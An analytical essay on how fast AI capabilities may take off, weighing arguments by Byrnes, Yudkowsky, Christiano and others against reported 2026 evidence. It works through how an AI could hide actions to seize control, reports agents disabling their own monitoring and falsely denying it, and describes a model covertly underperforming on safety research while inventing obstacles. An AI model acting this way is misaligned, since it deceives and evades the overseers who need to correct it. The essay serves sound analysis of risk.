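- Getting from the first version that seems relevant to superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of research. The authors of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, assume millions of person-years for a similar gap.
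- In calendar time, the same step would take between nothing and two years.

These numbers are low because language models learn by imitating human writing. Imitation makes them useful early, but Byrnes thinks it stops helping once they know what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games without human examples, and it would look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do anything important that language models could not, it would already have most of what it needed to surpass people. In Bostrom's terms, its recalcitrance would be low, so it could improve very quickly even without doing any research on itself.

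Christiano's usual objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes agrees that overlooked ideas of this kind are rare, but he gives examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize, which supports his point that rewards don't guarantee an early discovery. Another objection is that language models might discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubted this because he expected them only to help researchers the way search engines and programming tools do. He also was not sure he would care, because he was worried about what would happen after the discovery.

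It is also unclear how different the new kind of AI would have to be from language models. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the main steps towards today's chatbots, including neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer design in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He expects AGI to use neural networks too, since a brain is one. Researchers could apply much of what they know about inspecting and correcting language models to a successor that shares everything up to 2017, but very little of it to one that shares only the ideas of the 1950s.

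The brain shows that a better way of learning is possible, but not that only 30 person-years separate the first promising version from superintelligence, and the jump depends on that number. Korzekwa's finding that first versions are usually terrible suggests a longer gap. Byrnes would answer that the terrible versions will exist, but in research papers that hardly anyone reads. He also cannot think of anything that could hold the new AI back for hundreds of person-years once it was doing impressive work. But people often fail to foresee what will slow down a technology that nobody has built.

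If Byrnes is right, relying on iteration is risky. Developers might learn a great deal about aligning language models and find that little of it applies to the new kind of AI. They would also have almost no time to get the new AI's help, because by the time it could do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be easier. Byrnes thought that a group with a secret and a large lead could stretch out the takeoff by months at best. He concluded that researchers should prepare while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant.

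Smooth progress in language models is weak evidence against this argument, since Byrnes expects the jump to come from a different kind of AI. He would be wrong if language models became superintelligent, and he expected people to find out quite soon whether they would. A participant in *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* attributed a similar expectation of a new paradigm to Yudkowsky. The reply was that Yudkowsky should then expect AGI to take longer, because new paradigms rarely arrive within ten years. A longer wait would give people more time to prepare, but it wouldn't give them more experience with the dangerous kind of AI.

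### Yudkowsky's case that continuity would not help

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky also argued that people could experience abrupt events even if some underlying quantity changed smoothly. In his example, an AI that could act while hiding everything from its programmers would have a predecessor that could hide 95%, but the two might be only two hours apart.

Yudkowsky sketched one way this could happen. A laboratory uses an AI to help build smaller ones, then applies the next version to itself. The result is so good that the developers give it ten times as much computing power. The resulting AI realises that it should hide its abilities, secretly sets up a copy elsewhere on the internet and improves itself there. Yudkowsky stressed that his view did not depend on the details of this example. Every system in the scenario has a slightly weaker predecessor, but nobody has time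 to study the one that matters. This objection depends on progress being fast, so it is much weaker if each new version takes months to train.

His point that an AI has reason to wait until it can hide everything would apply even if progress were slow. Suppose an AI needs to take twenty separate actions to seize control, and people will stop it if they notice any of them. If it has a 95% chance of hiding each action, its chance of hiding all twenty is 36%. That rises to 54% at 97% per action, 67% at 98% and 82% at 99%. Suppose also that the AI values success at 100, getting caught at 0 and continued good behaviour at 60. It will behave perfectly until its chance of success passes 60%, which happens between 97% and 98% per action, so a small improvement in skill is enough to make it try to take over.

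The same calculation shows when people would get a warning. If developers are about to replace the AI with a successor that has different goals, it has little to gain from waiting. Suppose it values continued good behaviour at only 10. It will then act once its chance of success passes 10%, which happens when it can hide each action about 89% of the time. Its first attempt will probably fail, and that failure would warn people. An AI could also act too early because it misjudges its chances or is bad at waiting. Yudkowsky is right that smooth progress in ability need not produce smoothly worsening behaviour. But his conclusion that the weaker AI will do nothing holds only if that AI is patient and judges its own abilities well.

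He also doubted that people would react sensibly to warnings. Christiano had written that very powerful AI would emerge in a world where crazy things were already happening and everyone was probably alarmed. Yudkowsky compared this with Covid, which spread in fairly predictable waves. In September 2021, he complained that American regulators were still working slowly and that nobody was rushing to build more vaccine factories, since rich countries had most of the doses they needed. He thought people who worry about AI like to imagine a shock after which everyone adopts their favourite policies, whereas politicians would react in their own ways and might never discuss the most useful measures.

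Covid is a less clear example of failure, because governments closed schools and borders within weeks and the first vaccines arrived in under a year. It better supports the narrower claim that governments may react strongly but not in the way specialists want. After an AI accident, for instance, a government might ban the product involved but do nothing about how companies train the next model.

Yudkowsky's last reason matters most. He expected some early AI to learn to avoid actions that its operators would detect as bad, and most operators to be pleased with it. He thought more careful operators might realise that the AI was only learning not to get caught. They would stop and try to align it, but fail. If they then refused to continue, somebody else would go ahead and destroy the world.

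Yudkowsky rejects the premise that developers can remove the causes of an AI's faults, and gradual progress does little to support that premise. If he is right, researchers who get an extra year of warning will spend it on attempts that fail. But his view is itself a claim about how hard alignment is, and he did not derive it from anything about takeoff. He therefore cannot use it as evidence that alignment is hard, just as a moderate cannot assume that researchers will find a solution if they have time.

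### Does the 2025 book depend on a jump?

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticize the book, consider it the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for AI doom. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding remotely like today's (quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*).

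In *More Was Possible*, her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier (2025) argued that this conclusion still depends on a jump in AI capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning superintelligence. Collier thought this made sense only if existing AIs are so different from superintelligence that we can learn nothing from studying them. She wrote that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one attempt. She complained that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky had told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

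Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the main claims of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* do not require foom. Those claims are that people cannot reliably choose a powerful AI's goals, that it will probably want things that conflict with human survival, and that failure with the first AI able to take over would be permanent. He said the book's disaster story deliberately uses an AI that cannot improve itself much until after people have lost control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agreed that the argument explicitly does not depend on foom or on there being only one AI. Harms quotes the book's online supplement as calling the number of leading AIs a "hard call".

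Harms also rejected the idea that present research is irrelevant if people get only one attempt. He compared the problem to an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for a second mission. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is useful, but a failed mission still kills everyone. He thought work on weaker AIs was likewise useful but insufficient. He agreed that slower progress would help and that developers could learn from failures with weaker systems. But he did not think this counted as a second attempt at the real task, because a weak AI that tries to take over and fails poses a different and easier problem.

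In her answer to Harms, Collier withdrew her claim about foom, which she said had been too extreme. She still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. She objected mainly to the book's certainty. She agreed that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, and she thought gradual progress gave people a good chance of avoiding it, but no guarantee. She also doubted that any superintelligent AI could take over the world. It might need biological experiments that take a long time however clever it is, and much would depend on how people and other AIs responded.

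They then argued about Sable, the AI in the book's story. Its developers let it think for sixteen hours overnight, and it decides to acquire new skills and finds a way around its safety training. Collier read this as an AI waking up with new abilities and a new desire to escape. A commenter replied that Sable has more of the same general abilities it had before, and that earlier AIs in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining. The commenter compared the engineering advances behind Sable to those between successive OpenAI models, but conceded that progress would probably be a bit smoother in reality. Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares had based the long overnight run on OpenAI's o3 model, which had recently used a lot of computing power to do well on a reasoning test.

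Collier replied that if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier AIs, lessons from those AIs should help to contain it, and if those lessons are useless, there must have been a large change. Even Vaniver, a commenter who preferred the word "insufficient" to "irrelevant", thought that Sable goes rogue because it modifies itself into something dissimilar. But Collier's two options don't cover an AI that is almost the same as its predecessor and still faces a new situation because it can now win.

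MacAskill criticized Yudkowsky and Soares more for skipping the most important period, when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, than for assuming a jump. During that period, he argued, people could align a slightly better AI, then use its help to align the next one, and so on. He called it misguided to say that a gradual rise has little value just because the final attempt must succeed. He still expected fast progress. His best guess was that fully automated AI research would fit three to five years of progress into one, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger explosion.

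Bensinger's reply combined both kinds of pessimism. He thought progress probably would not stay smooth all the way to superintelligence, and noted that even Christiano had given a sudden takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. Christiano had also said in 2022 that he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he later lost the bet. Bensinger also thought a gradual takeoff would barely improve the odds, comparing it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

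Bensinger was equally unimpressed by the plan to have AIs do alignment research. He expected AIs that were only slightly better than people to admit they were stuck, deliberately mislead researchers, be confidently wrong, or make no visible progress. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of this outcome even if people also gained time by keeping untrusted AIs under control. This is a good question, because some alignment work is easy to check. For example, if an AI shows that it can sneak forbidden behaviour past a monitoring system, researchers learn about a real flaw whatever the AI's motives. Bensinger's worry is reasonable for work that is much harder to check, such as a theory of what a superintelligent AI will want.

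Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares move between two versions of their thesis. He had considerable sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with techniques like today's, but he objected when they dropped the condition about techniques. Gradual progress matters to that condition because it gives researchers time and better tools to replace today's techniques. So the book's argument does not depend on foom or a break in the trend of AI capabilities. To justify the certainty in its title, however, Yudkowsky and Soares must show that nothing people learn or build along the way will be good enough. A large jump would be a strong reason to believe this, and without one they need other reasons that are just as strong.

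### Ten models, each slightly better

Suppose a company builds ten models, each 10% more capable than the last, and only the tenth could act against people without being stopped. The tenth is 2.36 times as capable as the first but only 10% more capable than the ninth. Moderates hope for progress this gradual, but there is still a point after which a mistake is permanent.

The company could learn a great deal from the first nine models about how training shapes an AI. Researchers could give one model a hidden goal and see whether their tools detect it. They could test whether a correction that worked on the third model still works on the sixth, and whether the models behave differently when they think nobody is watching. They could also give a model a fake opportunity to escape and see whether it tries. If the company had gone straight from the first model to the tenth, it could not have run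 these tests on the eight models in between.

The company cannot observe how any of the nine models behaves when it can really win, because none of them can. Fake opportunities help only if the models believe they are real, and a more capable model will probably be better at spotting a fake. If all nine behave well, the company still has to decide whether they have good goals or are waiting for a real opportunity.

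How much nine well-behaved models should reassure the company depends on how likely a bad one is to give itself away. Suppose the company starts out thinking it equally likely that its training method produces good goals or bad ones, and that all ten models will share whichever kind it produces. After nine models with no sign of trouble, the results are:

| Chance that each model with bad goals gives itself away | Chance that all nine hide them | Remaining chance that the tenth has bad goals |
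|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 63% | 39% |
| 20% | 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Nine good results give the company no information about Yudkowsky's patient AI, shown in the top row, but are almost conclusive in the bottom row. The calculation assumes that the results are independent. If one model's ability to hide its goals makes it likely that the next can too, nine good results are weaker evidence. The company can move down the table by improving its tools for reading a model's thoughts, and it can test those tools on models in which it has planted goals.

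Bensinger described a similar case, in which a ruler feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. He argued that tests on a general who cannot succeed are not a reliable guide to how a general who can succeed will behave. This is true, but the general's character hardly changes on the day the last soldier arrives. A ruler who could read the general's mind could learn much of what he needed to know the day before. Bensinger answered that an AI will probably change in important ways as it becomes able to take over, and that any change the ruler made to the general's mind would have to work the first time it mattered. But if AI improves in ten small steps, the AI itself may change only slightly from the ninth model to the tenth, whereas a jump from the first model to the tenth would change both the AI and its situation at once.

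The company would also not know in advance that the tenth model was the dangerous one. Bensinger noted that nobody can tell from smooth trends in test scores at what score a dangerous ability will appear. The company might think it had five more models to learn from when it had one. However, the danger point also depends on people's defences. Suppose that the company and the outside world could stop any AI with up to 2.2 times the first model's capability. The ninth model, at 2.14 times, would be just below the limit. If the first nine models help people improve computer security and monitoring enough to raise the limit by 10%, to 2.42, the tenth model can be stopped too, and the eleventh, at 2.59, becomes the first that cannot. To stay safe in this way, people would have to improve their defences by about 10% for every new model, or stop building new models until their defences caught up.

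## Has AI progress since 2018 been continuous?

On the whole, AI progress since 2018 has been continuous. The leading AI companies have nearly always had a somewhat weaker model to study before they built a stronger one, and no measured jump in the models' abilities comes close to ten years of earlier progress. But progress has become much faster, and events have given less support to two other expectations about a gradual takeoff. The world economy is growing no faster than usual. AIs have misbehaved before any could cause a catastrophe, as Shah predicted, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed one of the most worrying cases.

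### Was GPT-3 a jump?

OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early test of the 2018 arguments. Its developers, Brown and colleagues (2020), reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns. That was ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type.

OpenAI's results support both Sempere's suspicion of a jump and Yudkowsky's view that GPT-3 was some evidence for gradual progress. OpenAI trained eight models of increasing size, and the models' error in predicting text fell along almost the same smooth curve up to GPT-3, the largest. Arithmetic improved far more abruptly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time, while GPT-3 got them all right.

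GPT-3's leap in results came partly from the team training no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. A model of intermediate size would probably have had intermediate results. In this respect GPT-3 was more like the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that Brunel made very large using mostly familiar methods, than like the atomic bomb.

### How steady improvement can produce a leap

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even more abruptly. This test puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's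 models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

A leap like this can come from perfectly steady progress. Suppose a puzzle takes 100 correct moves in a row, and an AI's chance of getting any one move wrong halves every two months:

| Month | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | 0.6% |
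| May | 2.5% | 8% |
| July | 1.25% | 28% |
| September | 0.63% | 53% |
| November | 0.31% | 73% |

The real test has a more complicated scoring system, and nobody has shown that the models improved in this way. But the example shows why we can't tell from a test score alone whether progress jumped. The score barely changes when a model improves before its first successes or after it nears 100%.

METR's "time horizon" avoids some of this trouble because it has no upper limit. It measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. For models released since 2024, METR estimated that it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. A graph of these results bends upward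 but has no gap.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looks for the same acceleration in other data. It compares four measures and finds strong evidence of faster progress in three: a broad capability index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. The best explanation was that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, arrived in 2024. They brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives an AI five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI thought companies had not been training their models for such conditions.

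Progress may have sped up mainly in tasks where a computer can check the answer, because those are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers work that is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who tracked only coding would overestimate how close AI is to replacing researchers.

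### The break in pretraining loss

The clearest break from a trend is in OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which were not public until November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the figures and proposed that companies use such measurements to set shared safety standards.

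Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, nine months of progress equal about 5.3 years at the old one. By AI Impacts' method, this would have put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its trend by November. The gain came over several models, though, so progress sped up rather than making a single leap.

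If loss were the only measure, AI would seem to have stood still for years before it took off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 had hardly lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nobody who used both would call them equally capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gave this as a reason for caution when he published Anthropic's loss curve in December.

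The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss fell sharply while two broad indexes of capability stayed on their trends. METR suggested on 5 December that this could be because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, which would include longer written reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

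The break may also look bigger than it is. Toby Ord worried that it was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had tested the models on little data and that GPT-4o split text into pieces differently from GPT-4. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offered a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the failure made the old trend unusually flat, and any recovery would look dramatic beside it.

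gw's explanation is only partly reassuring for alignment. If it is right, AI did not cause the acceleration, but improvements can accumulate unused and then take effect together. Christiano warned in 2018 that an abrupt takeoff could happen this way if people delayed using AI for AI research.

### Seven months ahead in hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

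These tests mostly measure how well an AI can exploit a known flaw in software. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported across 21 organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million worth of model use for the search, so people may have found more mainly because they looked harder. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

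Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar overall judgement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought there was no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time since earlier models. He added that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break itself.

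Seven months is far too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump, but it could still mean skipping a generation or two for a company that releases several models a year. Anthropic probably skipped less. Epoch AI found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, so Anthropic's researchers had an intermediate model before the one that alarmed them. The case supports the argument from iteration, because the company noticed a dangerous ability and restricted the model, but it also shows that outsiders may see only the last of these models.

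### Has economic growth sped up?

Growth figures show no sign of a takeoff. The world economy is still growing by about 3% a year. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). At that rate it would take about sixteen years to double, while Christiano's test requires the whole world economy to double in four.

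This does not refute Christiano, since output has not doubled within a single year either. But it leaves little time for a slow takeoff in his sense if superintelligence is close. Suppose superintelligence arrived early enough for world output to double during 2029. For output to have already doubled over the previous four years, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects superintelligence that early should therefore expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if every AI is only slightly better than the one before.

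AI companies' revenue is at least growing fast enough to make the test interesting. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Christiano's simple model, which adds AI's output to people's, can show what such rates would mean for his test. Suppose AI's output grew at one of them indefinitely while people's own output grew by 3% a year:

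| Yearly growth of AI output | Growth of world output in the four years before its first one-year doubling | Slow takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 2.0 times | Just |
| 4.7 times | 1.5 times | No |
| 8 times | 1.3 times | No |

Revenue is only a rough guide to what AI produces, and these rates may not last. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's growth had slowed to about 47% a quarter. But even that rate would multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year, which would fail the test.

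In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo had argued that the test measures the wrong thing. He thought people should care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk, and this could easily come before growth speeds up. AI can't transform the economy until it is cheaper than the workers it replaces and companies have built factories and robots. But a single very capable AI might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. It might only need to persuade the authorities that its safety measures worked.

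Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this comparison, but it does show that power can shift long before economic growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo preferred to call a takeoff slow if people get warnings from smaller failures, AIs are varied, many people are worried, several projects are close together, and the world has already become strange by the time the danger is greatest. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but they are much closer to what iteration depends on. A lot of evidence about warnings emerged in 2026.

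### Did weaker AIs fail where people could see?

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. An agent is an AI that carries out tasks on its own, for example by running programs or using websites. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for health data. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

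dprkay (2026) noted in *dprkay's Shortform* that OpenAI shut down its training service after a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July, during tests of how well agents exploit software flaws. METR also investigated how agents behaved and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

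In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported the case that was hardest to detect. Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as research to make AI more capable. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would often have been justified.

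A gap of this size is easy to miss. If the graded items were independent, researchers would need about 500 of each kind for a good chance of telling 10% from 16%. Someone reading the record of a single task might see only that the AI had failed at something difficult.

Moderates can find these failures quite reassuring because they came before any AI could take over, many people learned about them, and at least one led OpenAI to stop work and strengthen its safeguards. The AIs also showed little of the patience that Yudkowsky expected. An AI that was waiting until it was certain to win would not break into its own developer's computers while that developer could still shut it down. If such systems reveal their bad behavior this often, developers should get many chances to study the problem before it becomes fatal.

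Pessimists can answer that people know only about the failures somebody noticed, and that the underperformance was new. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so testing it would not have revealed the problem in GPT-6 Astra. The gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and a company that cannot explain a fault may end up training its models to hide it.

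Other evidence from 2026 supports the pessimists' worry about detection. METR's *Notes* describe a November study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models distinguished the two kinds better than earlier models did, often because an alignment test looked fake. If a model can detect when researchers are testing its behaviour, good results on those tests are weaker evidence that it is aligned.

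METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies already plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without anyone's knowledge. METR based this conclusion on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The record best supports one premise behind iteration, that weaker AIs will show faults before stronger ones can cause a catastrophe. It gives less support to the premise that developers will see most of those faults, and very little to the premise that they can remove the causes. The false denial about monitoring is the kind of early deception that Shah expected people to catch, but it doesn't show that catching one deception makes the next model honest.

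### Continuous but fast

Forecasters had begun to combine gradual progress with a short takeoff before most of these events. Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published the best-known model in 2023. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares its forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the last but the descent is still terrifying. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to reach superintelligence within another year.

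The model ranks AIs by effective compute, the computing power used to train them adjusted for improvements in method. Davidson was very unsure how much more an AI would need to do all jobs than to do a fifth of them. His estimates ranged from ten to a billion times as much, and he thought values around ten thousand were the most likely. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while. At that rate, ten thousand times as much would take four years, but AI would shorten the wait by attracting investment and helping with research.

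AI's help matters most near the end because of bottlenecks. If AI does half of a job instantly, people still have to do the other half. Davidson modeled this with a standard economic formula, set so that bottlenecks are fairly serious. With that setting, if AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and for free while people did the rest as before, research could go at most 1/(1 − *s*)² times as fast. The limit is about 1.6 times at 20%, 4 times at 50% and 100 times at 90%, so the speed of research can rise sharply even if the share rises smoothly.

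In a sample calculation in Astral Codex Ten, doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 4 million researcher-years by the time AI can do all the work, a hundred times as much as in 2020. The computers that trained the AI could run 100 million copies of it, which would finish the doubling in less than a month if they could work in parallel without waiting long for experiments. Sceptics doubt that they could, but most changes to the model's other assumptions only moved the date of the explosion.

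Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, and he guessed that investors would not fully recognize AI's potential until about 2034. Both dates now look much too late. The speed of progress has also surprised Christiano. Losing his mathematics bet with Yudkowsky gave him a reason to raise his chance of a fast takeoff from 30% towards 50%. He could make that change without expecting any single AI to be far more capable than its predecessors, because his test for a fast takeoff compares two periods of economic growth.

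By 2026, researchers had evidence as well as models of what happens when AI helps to build AI. In the second quarter, Anthropic's engineers typically merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. METR then spent eleven weeks investigating the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

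METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

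Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that doubling the pace of AI progress would require AI to make researchers far more than twice as productive. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must supply three times as much progress as before to double the total. But finding better methods also takes experiments, which need computing power. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, and the number of experiments stays the same, tripling the flow of new methods takes nine times as much work. Cotra allowed for good ideas becoming harder to find and guessed that AI was making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

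These numbers are much larger than the ones people were using a few months earlier. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that AI sped up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times somewhat later. In February, a simple model by METR's Thomas Kwa had predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. By November, Cotra calculated that if the acceleration was self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought events were running several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

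The weakest part of this case is the claim that AI caused the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observed that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning probably caused that speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps for the same reason. Each company had sped up only once, so the best available models were not improving four times as fast as before. According to dprkay, the data in METR's graph would also fit a substantial jump with Mythos followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep.

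METR saw evidence that its critics could not see, so its view deserves more weight than the public graph alone would justify. The next year should help show which explanation is right. If AI's contribution is compounding, both companies' models should soon improve faster than they do now. If each company has had its one large gain from reinforcement learning, both should continue at roughly their present speed. Even then, developers would have about half as long to study each advance as they had a few years ago.
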